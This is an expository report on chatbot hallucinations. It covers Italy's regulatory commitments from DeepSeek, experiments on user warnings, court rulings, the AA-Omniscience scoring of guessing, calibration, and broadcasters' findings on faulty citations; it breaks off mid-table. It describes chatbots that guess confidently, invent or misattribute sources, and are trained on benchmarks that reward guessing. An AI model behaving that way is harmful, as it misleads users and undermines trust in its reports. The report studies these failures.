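Neither the decision nor the form requires DeepSeek to show that its chatbot has become more accurate. They set no starting error rate, target or test questions. DeepSeek had 90 days to carry out the measures and then had to report that it had done so. AGCM described the aim as reducing the average quantity of hallucinations "in absolute value", which is hard to interpret without knowing how many questions people ask. If use of the chatbot doubled and its error rate fell by a third, it would give more false answers than before.

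The lack of an error target is understandable, because the authority considered the new warnings sufficient to answer the charge and treated DeepSeek's technical promise as a welcome extra. Its test was whether people could make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the service. An error target would have gone beyond that test, but the authority could have asked DeepSeek to publish its error rate, which would also have informed consumers.

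### Which regulator, and which companies

The authority had to ask Italy's communications regulator, AGCOM, for an opinion because the alleged practice took place online. AGCOM declined in *Delibera n. 273/25/CONS* (2025). It considered DeepSeek to be in effect a search engine, which would bring it under the EU's Digital Services Act, a law AGCOM itself enforces in Italy.

The competition authority tested this by asking Google and DeepSeek "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?"). Google returned results about a song of that name by the singer Dalida. DeepSeek replied that it was well and asked how the user was. AGCM concluded that a chatbot that searches the web only when the user turns on web search is not simply a search engine, and that consumer law would apply in any case. AGCOM reserved the right to bring its own case.

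The commitments bind only the companies that made them, as the lawyers' network GALA noted about the DeepSeek decision. On 16 November 2026, Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Antitrust* reported that the authority had a new case against Use AI, which sells access to several companies' models through one subscription. The authority is examining what Use AI tells customers about hallucinations, along with its trial offers, usage limits and cancellation rights.

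### Scepticism, checking and reliance

The Italian cases settled what the companies must display, but not whether people act differently after seeing it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments on this question and distinguishes scepticism, verification and reliance, which researchers often conflate. Scepticism is recognising that an answer may be wrong or may need checking. Verification is comparing the answer with another source. Reliance is letting the answer affect a decision.

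Suppose someone in Turin asks DeepSeek when a tax payment is due and gets the wrong date. They may read the banner and suspect the date is wrong, but be too busy to look it up. They may look it up on an old web page that has the same wrong date. Or they may distrust the answer so much that they ring an accountant without checking it. A banner most directly affects users' scepticism, but a sceptical user will not necessarily check the answer or find the error.

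In an experiment included in Blanchard and colleagues' review, Liu and colleagues planted plausible false information in a chatbot's replies while 77 participants solved quizzes, summarised articles and planned trips. Some of those who relied too much on the chatbot hesitated over the false information but accepted it anyway. They were already somewhat sceptical, so more scepticism would not necessarily have helped them.

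Most researchers measure only reliance and infer the earlier steps from it. If a warning has no effect on people's decisions, they can't tell whether people failed to notice it, did not believe it or could not find the chatbot's mistake. A company that wanted to improve its warning would need to know the reason.

### What general warnings do

The trial closest to the Italian remedy was published in 2026 by Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu. They gave medical students diagnostic advice from ChatGPT and showed only some of them the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the warning did not change how much the students followed the advice. This does not prove that the students were wrong to follow it, because ignoring good advice is also a mistake. But it weakens the case for expecting a similar sentence under a chat box to make people more careful.

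Spearing and colleagues (2025) tested how a misleading AI-written article influenced people's reasoning, in two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. In both, they warned some participants beforehand about why AI-generated information can be untrustworthy. The warning lowered general trust in such information but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A simple disclaimer, which they tried in the first experiment, did not help either. Correcting the article's specific claims, which they tried in the second, did help. Participants read an article rather than talking to a chatbot, so the result may not carry over exactly, but it shows that people can become more sceptical of AI in general and still believe a particular falsehood.

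A warning can also make people too sceptical. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) asked 400 participants to answer logic questions from the US law school admission test and to estimate numbers from images. Participants answered each question alone, then again after receiving advice from a language model. The researchers tried three ways of making people more careful: a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words the model was unsure about, and advice that implied the answer without stating it. All three reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) in at least some settings, but they generally failed to improve appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice). In some settings, participants became more confident after making the wrong choice about whether to rely on the model.

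A warning can reduce over-reliance without helping the user. Suppose a chatbot gets 80 of 100 answers right and a user accepts all 100. After a warning, the user rejects 20 at random because they can't tell right answers from wrong ones. On average, 16 of the rejected answers are right and 4 are wrong, so the user now accepts 16 wrong answers instead of 20. But if only half of the user's replacement answers are right, the total number of correct answers falls from 80 to 74.

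The example may make warnings look worse than they are, because people do not reject answers completely at random and can often look things up instead of guessing. A banner that persuades someone to check a drug dose with a pharmacist could do a lot of good even if it slows other users down. The experiments do not rule out such rare but valuable effects, but they give regulators little reason to assume that a general warning will protect most users.

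### Saying where a system fails

Warnings seem to work better when they tell people what to look for. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested short descriptions of the kinds of cases in which an AI system did well or badly. Their 225 participants used AI help to spot fake reviews, classify satellite images and identify birds. Blanchard and colleagues report that the descriptions helped people detect errors and rely on the AI appropriately across the three tasks.

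This makes sense because a description of where a system fails helps the user separate good answers from bad ones, which a banner under every answer does not. For a chatbot, the equivalent might be "This system often gives last year's tax thresholds when web search is off." A user could then turn on web search or look up the threshold. To write such a description, the provider would first have to test its chatbot's accuracy and find out where it fails.

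There are two reasons for caution. The AI systems in the experiment sorted reviews and pictures into categories, and their failures are easier to describe than those of a chatbot that can discuss anything. A description also goes out of date when the provider changes the model. If the new version handles tax thresholds well but gets pension ages wrong, users relying on the old description would check the wrong thing.

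DeepSeek's extra warning on medical, legal and financial answers is more specific than a general banner, since it appears where mistakes are likely to do most harm, but it does not describe the kind of mistake to expect. Blanchard and colleagues found no study comparing how closely people examine answers on different subjects, so nobody knows whether a warning limited to sensitive subjects works better than one shown everywhere. The trial with medical students is not encouraging, because it dealt only with medical advice, a sensitive subject.

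Links to sources appear to reduce reliance on wrong answers more dependably than general warnings do, probably because they make checking easier. Better models would also help, but not by as much as their test scores suggest. In a study by Bean and colleagues, 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios. The language models identified relevant conditions in 94.9 per cent of cases on their own, but members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5 per cent, no better than people using their usual resources. Much of that gap seems to arise in the conversation between the person and the chatbot, which a notice about hallucinations does not address.

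### What a warning does for the company

A warning may help the company that posts it even if it does little for users. In March 2025, DeepSeek's terms of use made users solely responsible for the consequences of acting on its outputs. Two North American rulings suggest that courts will sometimes let a company shift responsibility this way, depending on what the chatbot is for and who is harmed.

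In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot wrongly replied that a passenger could claim the reduction after travelling, though it linked to a page with the correct policy. Air Canada refused to pay, arguing among other things that the chatbot was a separate entity responsible for its own actions. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the airline's website against another. It held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded about 650 Canadian dollars in damages.

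*Moffatt* is a limited guide to warnings because the dispute was about correct information elsewhere on the website, not a notice that the chatbot could be wrong. The tribunal's reasoning could still be used against a company that relied on such a notice. Customers ask an airline's chatbot about the airline's own rules, which the airline is best placed to know, so customers warned to check the answer would have to go back to the same company.

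In *Walters v. OpenAI*, by contrast, the warnings helped the company. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit brought by a US gun-rights group. ChatGPT falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group. Riehl soon found that this was false and did not publish it. Walters sued for defamation, and in May 2025 a state court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI without a trial.

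The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact, partly because ChatGPT and OpenAI's terms had warned him that it could be wrong. Walters also lost because the court found that he had not shown OpenAI to be at fault and could not recover damages. OpenAI might well have won even with weaker warnings, so the judgment does not establish that a disclaimer is a complete defence.

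Riehl was also an unusually careful reader, which helped OpenAI. He was sceptical of the answer, checked it and did not rely on it, so Walters suffered little harm. A harder case would be a neighbour who saw the same warnings but believed a similar story and repeated it, because the warnings would not have prevented the damage. This is close to noyb's objection in the Holmen complaint.

The two rulings are compatible because they concern different relationships. Moffatt was a customer who lost money by relying on a company's statement about its own fares. Walters was a third party, and the only person known to have read the false statement about him did not believe it. Both rulings came from low in the court system, and neither binds courts elsewhere.

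In later rulings, courts have held lawyers responsible for checking the citations a chatbot gives them and have not excused invented ones as faults in the tool. Blanchard and colleagues cite several such cases, including *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, which a federal court in Oregon decided in December 2025. A public database listed 1,434 cases of AI hallucinations in legal proceedings worldwide by 14 May 2026. Invented citations still reach the courts, even though lawyers have had more reason than most people to know about the problem since courts began sanctioning them for it in 2023.

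## Testing whether chatbots admit what they do not know

The warnings that Italy obtained from DeepSeek, Mistral and Nova AI appear under right and wrong answers alike. A chatbot that says "I don't know" when it lacks the answer gives the user a warning where it is useful. Since November 2025, Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently of their developers, has measured how often models do this. It found that some of the most knowledgeable models guess on more than half of the questions they cannot answer correctly.

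### The questions and the grading

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of the company's test. It had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, in fields such as law, health, business and software engineering. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed ambiguous ones. Only an expert would know the answers. To answer one question, for example, a chatbot must give the heating value of coal coke in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place.

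The model has no web search and no documents, so it can use only what it learned in training. It is instructed to be clear when it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". A second model then grades each reply. For the coal coke question, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct because it is accurate but not detailed enough, and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain, the answer counts as not attempted.

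Besides accuracy, which treats a declined question as not correct, Artificial Analysis calculates two figures from these grades:

- The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model got right. It is the share of the remaining questions on which the model gave a wrong answer, instead of declining or giving a partially correct one.
- The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It runs from −100 to 100, and declining neither adds nor subtracts anything.

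A hallucination rate of 60 per cent means that when the model failed to give the right answer, it gave a wrong one 60 per cent of the time. It does not mean that 60 per cent of the model's answers are false.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis moved to a second version, AA-Omniscience v1.1. It removed questions that had become too easy or were already public, corrected faulty ones and added new ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). The current set has 3,000 questions, all private, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Keeping them private makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers.

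### Two models and 100 questions

Suppose two models each answer 100 questions, and none of their answers is partially correct.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60 | 50 |
| Wrong answers | 24 | 2 |
| Declined | 16 | 48 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 24 of 40, or 60% | 2 of 50, or 4% |
| Net score | 36 | 48 |
| Share of given answers that are right | 60 of 84, or 71% | 50 of 52, or 96% |

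Model A is more accurate, but a user who receives an answer from model B has much better reason to believe it. Which model is better depends on what the user does next. A researcher who checks every answer may prefer A, which gives ten more right answers, even though some time is lost on false leads. Someone who will act on the answer immediately, for instance by taking a medicine, is safer with B.

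The hallucination rate is a poor guide on its own, because a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. The lowest rate on an earlier version of Artificial Analysis's results page was 1 per cent, for a very small model called MiniCPM5-1B. The model must have declined almost every question it could not answer.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose model A learns the answers to ten of the questions it used to decline. It now gets 70 right and 24 wrong and declines 6. It makes no new mistakes, but its hallucination rate rises from 60 per cent to 80 per cent (24 of 30), because the rate is calculated only over questions the model did not answer correctly, and there are now fewer of those. Its net score rises from 36 to 46, which describes the change better.

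This matters for the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, which uses accuracy and the hallucination rate separately. Accuracy has a weight of 10 per cent, and the share of failures in which the model gave no wrong answer has a weight of 5 per cent. Model A would earn 8 points from these two measures both before it learned the ten answers (6 from the first and 2 from the second) and afterwards (7 and 1).

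### Results from October and November 2026

Several of the leading models resemble either A or B. The published figures come from three Artificial Analysis pages: *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (28 October 2026), *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (17 November 2026), and the results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the published ones.

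| Model and effort setting | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers per 100 questions | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (maximum) | 79% | about 57% | about 12 | about 87% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (maximum) | about 65–79% | 59% | about 12–21 | about 76–86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (maximum) | about 65% | 50% | about 17 | about 79% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 11% | about 5 | about 93% |
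| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 4% | about 2 | about 96% |

Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79 per cent of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The 12-point difference means that about 12 answers in 100 were wrong, or 57 per cent of the 21 questions it did not get right. The accuracy of Claude Opus 5.5 was calculated in the same way from its net score of 48. The range for GPT-6.2 Astra is based on its second place in accuracy, behind Fable 5.2. The last column leaves out partially correct answers.

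Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon show why both figures are necessary. Fable is far more likely to guess when it lacks the answer, but it still has the higher net score, 67 against 46, because it gives about 31 more right answers per 100 questions and about 10 more wrong ones. Opus 5.5 is only about 7 points more accurate than Gemini 4 Carbon and gives roughly three and a half times as many wrong answers, so Carbon has the higher net score.

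Differences this large between companies with comparable technology suggest that much of the guessing comes from how developers train their models and is not an unavoidable result of missing knowledge. But even within one company's range, a more accurate model can also guess more. From Argon to Carbon, Google gained 10 points of accuracy, but the hallucination rate rose from 4 to 11 per cent. On the older version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5 (67.2 against 65.4 per cent) but also guessed more (72.6 against 63.6 per cent). The two changes cancelled out in the net score.

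All of these models are well ahead of those from the year before. In November 2025, GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 shared the highest accuracy, 39 per cent, and GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. Only three of 36 models had a net score above zero, which means more right answers than wrong ones, and the best score was 4.8. The questions have changed since then, but that cannot explain a rise from 4.8 to 67. When the company compared the two versions of the test, models scored 2 points lower on average on the new one.

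The figures do not measure how often an ordinary user gets a wrong answer. Users ask easier questions than those in the test, and many chatbots can search the web. Jackson and colleagues argue that the test still matters for chatbots that can search, because a model has to recognise a gap in its knowledge to search at the right time. The company also tests models under an instruction that explicitly favours declining. Few users would type such an instruction, so the same model may guess more in a normal chat. The two Gemini models with the lowest rates were available only to selected users when the company published their results.

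The best model also varied by subject. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law and software engineering, GPT-5.1 in business and Grok 4 in health. The questions were all in English, and many of the sources came from English-speaking countries, so the rankings may not hold elsewhere, such as for questions in Italian about Italian law.

### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

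In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, a group that included OpenAI researchers, offered an explanation for why models guess. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. On three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

The first part of Kalai and colleagues' argument concerns pre-training, when a model learns to produce likely text. A model can learn grammar from patterns in millions of examples, but it can't work out Kalai's birthday from other people's. If the training text contains the date once or not at all, the model can still produce a plausible date. Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that the goals of pre-training would lead to some errors even if the training text contained none.

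The second part explains why later training does not remove the habit. Developers compare their models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing a birthday at random therefore gives a model about one chance in 365 of gaining a point it would not get by answering "I don't know". Over thousands of questions, a model that guesses will score higher than an equally knowledgeable one that admits its gaps, so a developer who wants a high ranking has a reason to prefer the model that guesses.

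Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to announce the penalty in the question. Let *p* be the model's chance of being right, and suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points and declining earns 0. The expected score from answering is

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

This is greater than zero, and so better than declining, when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). Under ordinary grading *k* is zero, so any chance of being right, however small, makes a guess worthwhile. Now suppose that the examiner wants answers only when the model's confidence is above some threshold *t*. Setting the penalty at

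*k* = *t*/(1 − *t*)

makes *k*/(1 + *k*) equal to *t*, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*. For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is exactly 75 per cent confident then expects 0.75 − (3 × 0.25) = 0, the same as if it had declined.

Applied to models A and B, the rule gives these scores:

| Confidence threshold | Points lost for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
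|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 50 |
| One third | 0.5 | 48 | 49 |
| 50% | 1 | 36 | 48 |
| 75% | 3 | −12 | 44 |
| 90% | 9 | −156 | 32 |

Model A scores higher than Model B under ordinary grading, but lower when the penalty for a wrong answer is only half a point. The table shows what each model would score if its behavior did not change with the penalty. A model that could judge its own confidence would decline to answer more often as the penalty rose, which is the purpose of announcing the penalty.

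AA-Omniscience puts part of this into practice. Its net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50 per cent. But models are told only that declining is better than being wrong, not what the penalty is. A model that is 60 per cent confident would gain on average by answering, but it might reasonably read the instructions as a request to decline.

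### Objections to the penalty

A program that declined every question would have a net score of zero, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models in November 2025. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but point out that no model did this, and that even the most cautious one attempted 42 per cent of the questions. They suggest that a later version could halve the penalty, so that a model that answered everything and got half right would score 25 instead of zero. This would lower the threshold for a worthwhile guess to a one-in-three chance of success, so a guess with a 40 per cent chance would be worth making. The change would reduce the advantage of declining questions by restoring some of the incentive to guess.

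No single confidence threshold suits every user. Someone trying to remember the name of a film loses little by hearing a wrong title and may recognise the right one, but a nurse checking a dose needs far more certainty. In a test, the examiner can choose a threshold and state it in the question. Most chatbot users would not think to set one, so the provider or deployer would have to choose for them.

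The formula also ignores the inconvenience to users when a chatbot declines to answer. If a chatbot declines half of its questions, people may move to a competitor that always answers, even if many of its answers are wrong. This gives companies a commercial reason to tolerate guessing, which would remain even if benchmarks improved. A hallucination score that makes up 5 per cent of a ranking also does little to offset the many other tests that still give no credit for an honest refusal, which is why Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change.

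A penalty for wrong answers does not prevent errors made with high confidence. If the training text repeats a popular myth many times and corrects it only once, the model may have 95 per cent confidence in the myth. It will give the wrong answer at any confidence threshold below 95 per cent. The penalty therefore works only to the extent that the model's confidence matches its actual chance of being right.

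### Calibration

A chatbot is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions and gives a confidence level for each answer. It gives 90 per cent for 50 answers and gets 45 of them (90 per cent) right. It gives 60 per cent for the other 50 and gets 30 of them (60 per cent) right. The chatbot is perfectly calibrated, although a quarter of its answers are wrong. If it had given 90 per cent for all 100 answers, its accuracy would have been the same, but it would have been overconfident.

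The penalty works when a chatbot is calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. With a confidence threshold of 75 per cent, each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 3. If a calibrated chatbot answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 75 right, it gains 75 points and loses 75, for a total of zero. If it answers only the 50 questions on which it is 90 per cent confident, it gains 45 points and loses 15, for a total of 30.

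Good calibration is not always useful. A chatbot that gets 75 of 100 answers right and attaches "75 per cent" to all of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user cannot tell which 25 to doubt. To be useful, confidence figures must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Researchers call this property discrimination.

AA-Omniscience measures neither property directly, because it records only whether the model answered and does not collect a confidence figure. A low hallucination rate could come from a model that accurately identifies which questions it can answer, or from one that declines many questions it would have answered correctly. Model B in the earlier example declined 48 questions. If it would have answered 40 of those correctly, it was too cautious, but the test would not show this.

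The grading rules also have no separate category for hedged answers. One example given to the grader concerns a philosophical thought experiment about fake barns, which Carl Ginet first proposed. The sample reply is that the model does not know who proposed it, but that it could have been Alvin Goldman or Carl Ginet. The grader has to count this as not attempted, like a bare "I don't know", even though it is much more helpful to a user because it narrows the search to two names and is open about the doubt.

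### What users infer from the wording

Even a well-calibrated model can mislead people if its text does not show its uncertainty. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) showed people a language model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which for multiple-choice questions comes from the probabilities the model assigns to the options.

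When people read the model's normal explanations, they overestimated how often it was right. They were also worse at telling right answers from wrong ones than the model's internal confidence was. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Users may take a long, fluent answer as a sign of knowledge, but a language model can write one just as easily when it is guessing.

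Steyvers and colleagues then changed the explanations so that the wording matched the model's internal confidence, openly stating uncertainty where confidence was low. People's estimates moved closer to the model's, and they became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The answers were no more accurate than before, but transparency improved because users received information that the model's probabilities already contained and the usual wording had left out.

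This result is more encouraging than most results for general warnings, probably because the wording varied with the chance of error. The experiments used models now several generations old, so the size of the gap may differ in current chatbots. The method also requires the model's internal confidence to be reasonably accurate. If a model assigns high confidence to a myth, expressing that confidence faithfully will make the user more certain of the myth.

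Expressing uncertainty in words also has practical limits. One reader may take "probably" to mean 60 per cent and another 90 per cent, and if a chatbot hedges every sentence, readers can ignore the hedges as easily as a warning banner.

### Right once and right every time

GPT-6.2 Astra guesses on 59 per cent of the hard questions it fails to answer correctly in AA-Omniscience. But Faisal (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that it was the most consistent model in Humanity's First Exam, Google's test of easy questions. AA-Omniscience covers facts the model may never have learned, while Kelly and colleagues used Humanity's First Exam to examine tasks that a model can do but does not do every time.

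The researchers collected ideas from social media posts about embarrassing AI mistakes and then wrote new questions, which had to be simple, relatable and surprising for a leading model to get wrong. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

Models with the same average score can have different patterns of error. Suppose one model always gets the same 90 of 100 questions right and the other 10 wrong. A second model always gets 80 right and has an even chance on each of the other 20 each time it tries. On a single try, both average 90 per cent. If each model gets four tries at every question and needs only one right answer, the first still scores 90 per cent, but the second scores about 99. If all four answers must be right, the first still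 scores 90 and the second about 81.

In Google's test, the top five models all reached 100 per cent on families of four related questions when a single success in four tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, over repeated tries and across the variants, they scored between 80.5 and 92.4 per cent. Among all 18 models, the gap between the two measures ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points. The models with the largest gaps could often find the right answer but did not give it reliably.

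Repeating a question can expose this kind of error, though it may not expose a missing fact. If a chatbot counts four mugs on one try and five on the next, at least one answer is wrong. A provider could run a question several times before replying and have the chatbot express doubt when the results differ. A user can do a rough version of this by asking again in a new chat. Anyone who saw the three birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Kalai together would have been suspicious, though each looked like an ordinary date on its own.

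Repeating a question takes time and computing power, and it does not reveal a mistake that the model makes every time. The first of the two imaginary models would give 10 wrong answers with complete consistency. Agreement between tries is therefore weaker evidence than agreement with an independent source. Longer reasoning does not fix every kind of error either. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning before the answer helped much less with pictures, the main source of errors, than with text and symbols.

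## Chatbots that cite sources and the European broadcasters' study

A chatbot that searches the web can link its answer to an independent source so the user can check it. But in 2025, journalists from 22 public broadcasters found significant sourcing faults in 31 per cent of chatbots' answers about the news and significant inaccuracies in 20 per cent. Good links can help people reject wrong answers, but people seldom open them.

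### From question to citation

The model first decides whether to search. If it does, it turns the user's message into one or more short queries, and a search engine returns a list of pages. After processing text from these pages, the model may write further queries. In a common design, the model then writes the answer and marks which pages support which sentences, and the interface displays the marks as links.

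Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, studied these steps in 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also gave the same 1,000 prompts to one model from each company. GPT-5.3-chat searched the web in response to 140 of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in response to 825. The system prompt explains some of the variation between models. When the researchers gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched for 478 prompts instead of 634, still far more than GPT-5.3-chat did.

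Searching usually made the answers more accurate. On the prompts that led GPT-5.3-chat to search, its answers scored 3.50 out of 5 for factuality, compared with 2.81 when the researchers switched search off. Claude Sonnet 4.6, however, scored slightly lower with search (3.29) than without it (3.41).

Google says its AI search features use a "query fan-out" technique, issuing several related searches for one question. *Measuring AI Search Visibility for AEO and GEO* (2026) notes that outsiders cannot observe how a chatbot expands a question into searches, and that the cited sources can vary from one occasion to the next.

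Some answers have no links. *What Drives AI Citations?* (2026), a study of how often chatbots cite companies' websites, collected answers to 651 queries between June and September 2026. ChatGPT cited an average of two pages per answer and gave no citations in 31 per cent of answers. Gemini cited an average of ten pages and gave no citations in 16 per cent. Perplexity, a chatbot built around web search, gave no citations in 96 per cent. The proportions could be quite different for news questions.

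### How a citation can fail

An answer can mix retrieved text with what the model learned in training, so a link may appear beside a claim that did not come from the linked page. Amani and colleagues also found claims that came from search results the chatbot did not cite.

The examples below come from the EBU and BBC's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the broadcasters' study. (The EBU is the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters.)

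| Fault | Example | What a user who checks will find |
|---|---|---|
| The page does not exist | Several chatbots gave Norway's NRK plausible links to pages that had never existed | An error message |
| The page does not support the claim | Perplexity wrote that the German news programme Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian | A real article without that description |
| The chatbot credits the wrong source | Gemini credited Canada's CBC with a claim about the Los Angeles fires but linked to the US broadcaster NPR | Possibly a true claim, but not from CBC |
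| The source is out of date | Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" | A BBC article from 2006 |

Providers could routinely detect most missing pages by having a program try to open each link before the user sees it. Yet *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that even systems with document retrieval invented 3 to 13 per cent of the web addresses they cited.

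A citation to a real page that does not support the claim is harder to detect, because a person or program has to read the page and compare it with the answer. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a survey of research on AI search, cites work in which Xu and colleagues classified about 11 per cent of 98,020 separate claims in AI answers as insufficiently supported.

The vaccine example would pass both checks, since the page exists and presumably reported a trial, but the chatbot missed the date. In another answer, Perplexity treated a satirical column about Tesla drivers as serious. Its account of the column may have been faithful, but a reader would not have known that the column was a joke.

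More links do not necessarily make an answer easier to check. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine VRT pages but referred to only three in its answer. The others included an article on first-class train seats and one from 2012 about a mumps outbreak. Journalists at Finland's Yle used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the text.

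### What the broadcasters found

The 22 broadcasters came from 18 countries, including Canada, Georgia, Ukraine and the United States, and worked in 14 languages. In late May and early June 2025, they put 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from audiences and included "How many people died in the Myanmar earthquake?" Each broadcaster asked the chatbots to use its own reporting where possible.

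Journalists at the broadcasters then judged 2,709 answers. They rated each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, added opinion and separation of fact from opinion. For each criterion, they chose between no issues, some issues, significant issues and "don't know". They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers and at least a minor one in 81 per cent.

| Chatbot | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue | Significant accuracy issue |
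|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 18–22% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 18–22% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18–22% |
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 18–22% |
| All four | 45% | 31% | 20% |

The chatbots were about equally accurate, but Gemini had significant sourcing faults three times as often as ChatGPT and nearly five times as often as the other two. A reader could not have judged Gemini's accuracy from the quality of its links, or vice versa.

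Gemini gave no direct link in 42 per cent of its answers. In 54 per cent, it made a wrong or unverifiable sourcing claim, such as "according to CBC News" with no CBC page to support it. The EBU and BBC suggest that this may have happened because the questions asked for a particular broadcaster's reporting, and Gemini named the broadcaster without linking to it. If so, the 72 per cent figure overstates how often an ordinary user would have seen such faults, because few people name a broadcaster in their question.

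Accuracy varied with the subject. Excluding sourcing problems, 47 per cent of answers about the earthquake's death toll had significant issues, compared with 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. Chatbots had particular trouble with facts that had changed recently. Copilot named Francis as the current pope and, in the same answer, gave the date of his death. The chatbots refused to answer only 17 of 3,113 questions in the wider set that included local ones.

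The judges were not neutral, because public broadcasters compete with chatbots for audiences and want more control over how AI companies use their journalism. CBC/Radio-Canada is among several media organisations suing OpenAI over copyright. The judges may also have been stricter than ordinary readers about how a chatbot presented their own work. Still, they published many of the faulty answers with the links, and whether a link is dead or a quotation has been altered depends little on who is judging.

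The BBC had run a smaller study in December 2024, which allows a rough comparison. The share of answers in the BBC's tests with a significant issue fell from 51 to 37 per cent in six months, and the share with a significant accuracy issue fell from 31 to 25 per cent. Gemini and Copilot became more accurate, while ChatGPT and Perplexity did not. The BBC had switched from paid to free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, so the two rounds did not test quite the same products.

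The 2025 figures are old for a technology that changes this quickly. DW, one of the German participants, mentions plans to look for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis in *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still relied on the October 2025 results. It also reported that 10 per cent of people use chatbots for news, up from 7 per cent the year before. Reuters asked the companies to comment on the findings, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*.

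A narrower test from August 2026 had more encouraging results. NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, asked chatbots and search engines about false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reported that the chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than the search engines, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. Debunking a known falsehood is a different task from reporting the news with correct links, so the test does not replace the broadcasters' study.

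Sourcing errors can also reduce trust in the organisation that a chatbot credits, even when that organisation never published the claim. In BBC research published alongside the study, 42 per cent of UK adults said that errors in an AI news summary would make them trust the original news source less.

### An experiment with links and explanations

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) tested how links affect people who are trying to answer a question, rather than checking links as part of their job as the broadcasters were. In August 2024, 308 adults in the United States each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers, such as "Do more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil?" For each question, they saw one reply from an invented chatbot called "Theta", which the researchers had prepared in advance.

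Theta answered four questions correctly and four incorrectly, but the participants did not know this. It gave either an answer alone or an answer with an explanation, three links, or both. Every participant saw each format once with a correct answer and once with an incorrect one. They could open the links but were asked not to search the web themselves, and nobody told them whether their own answers were correct.

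An explanation here meant a paragraph of facts supporting the answer. It did not have to describe how the model reached the answer. Whether displayed reasoning does that is a separate problem.

| Theta's reply | Participants who agreed when Theta was right | Participants who agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
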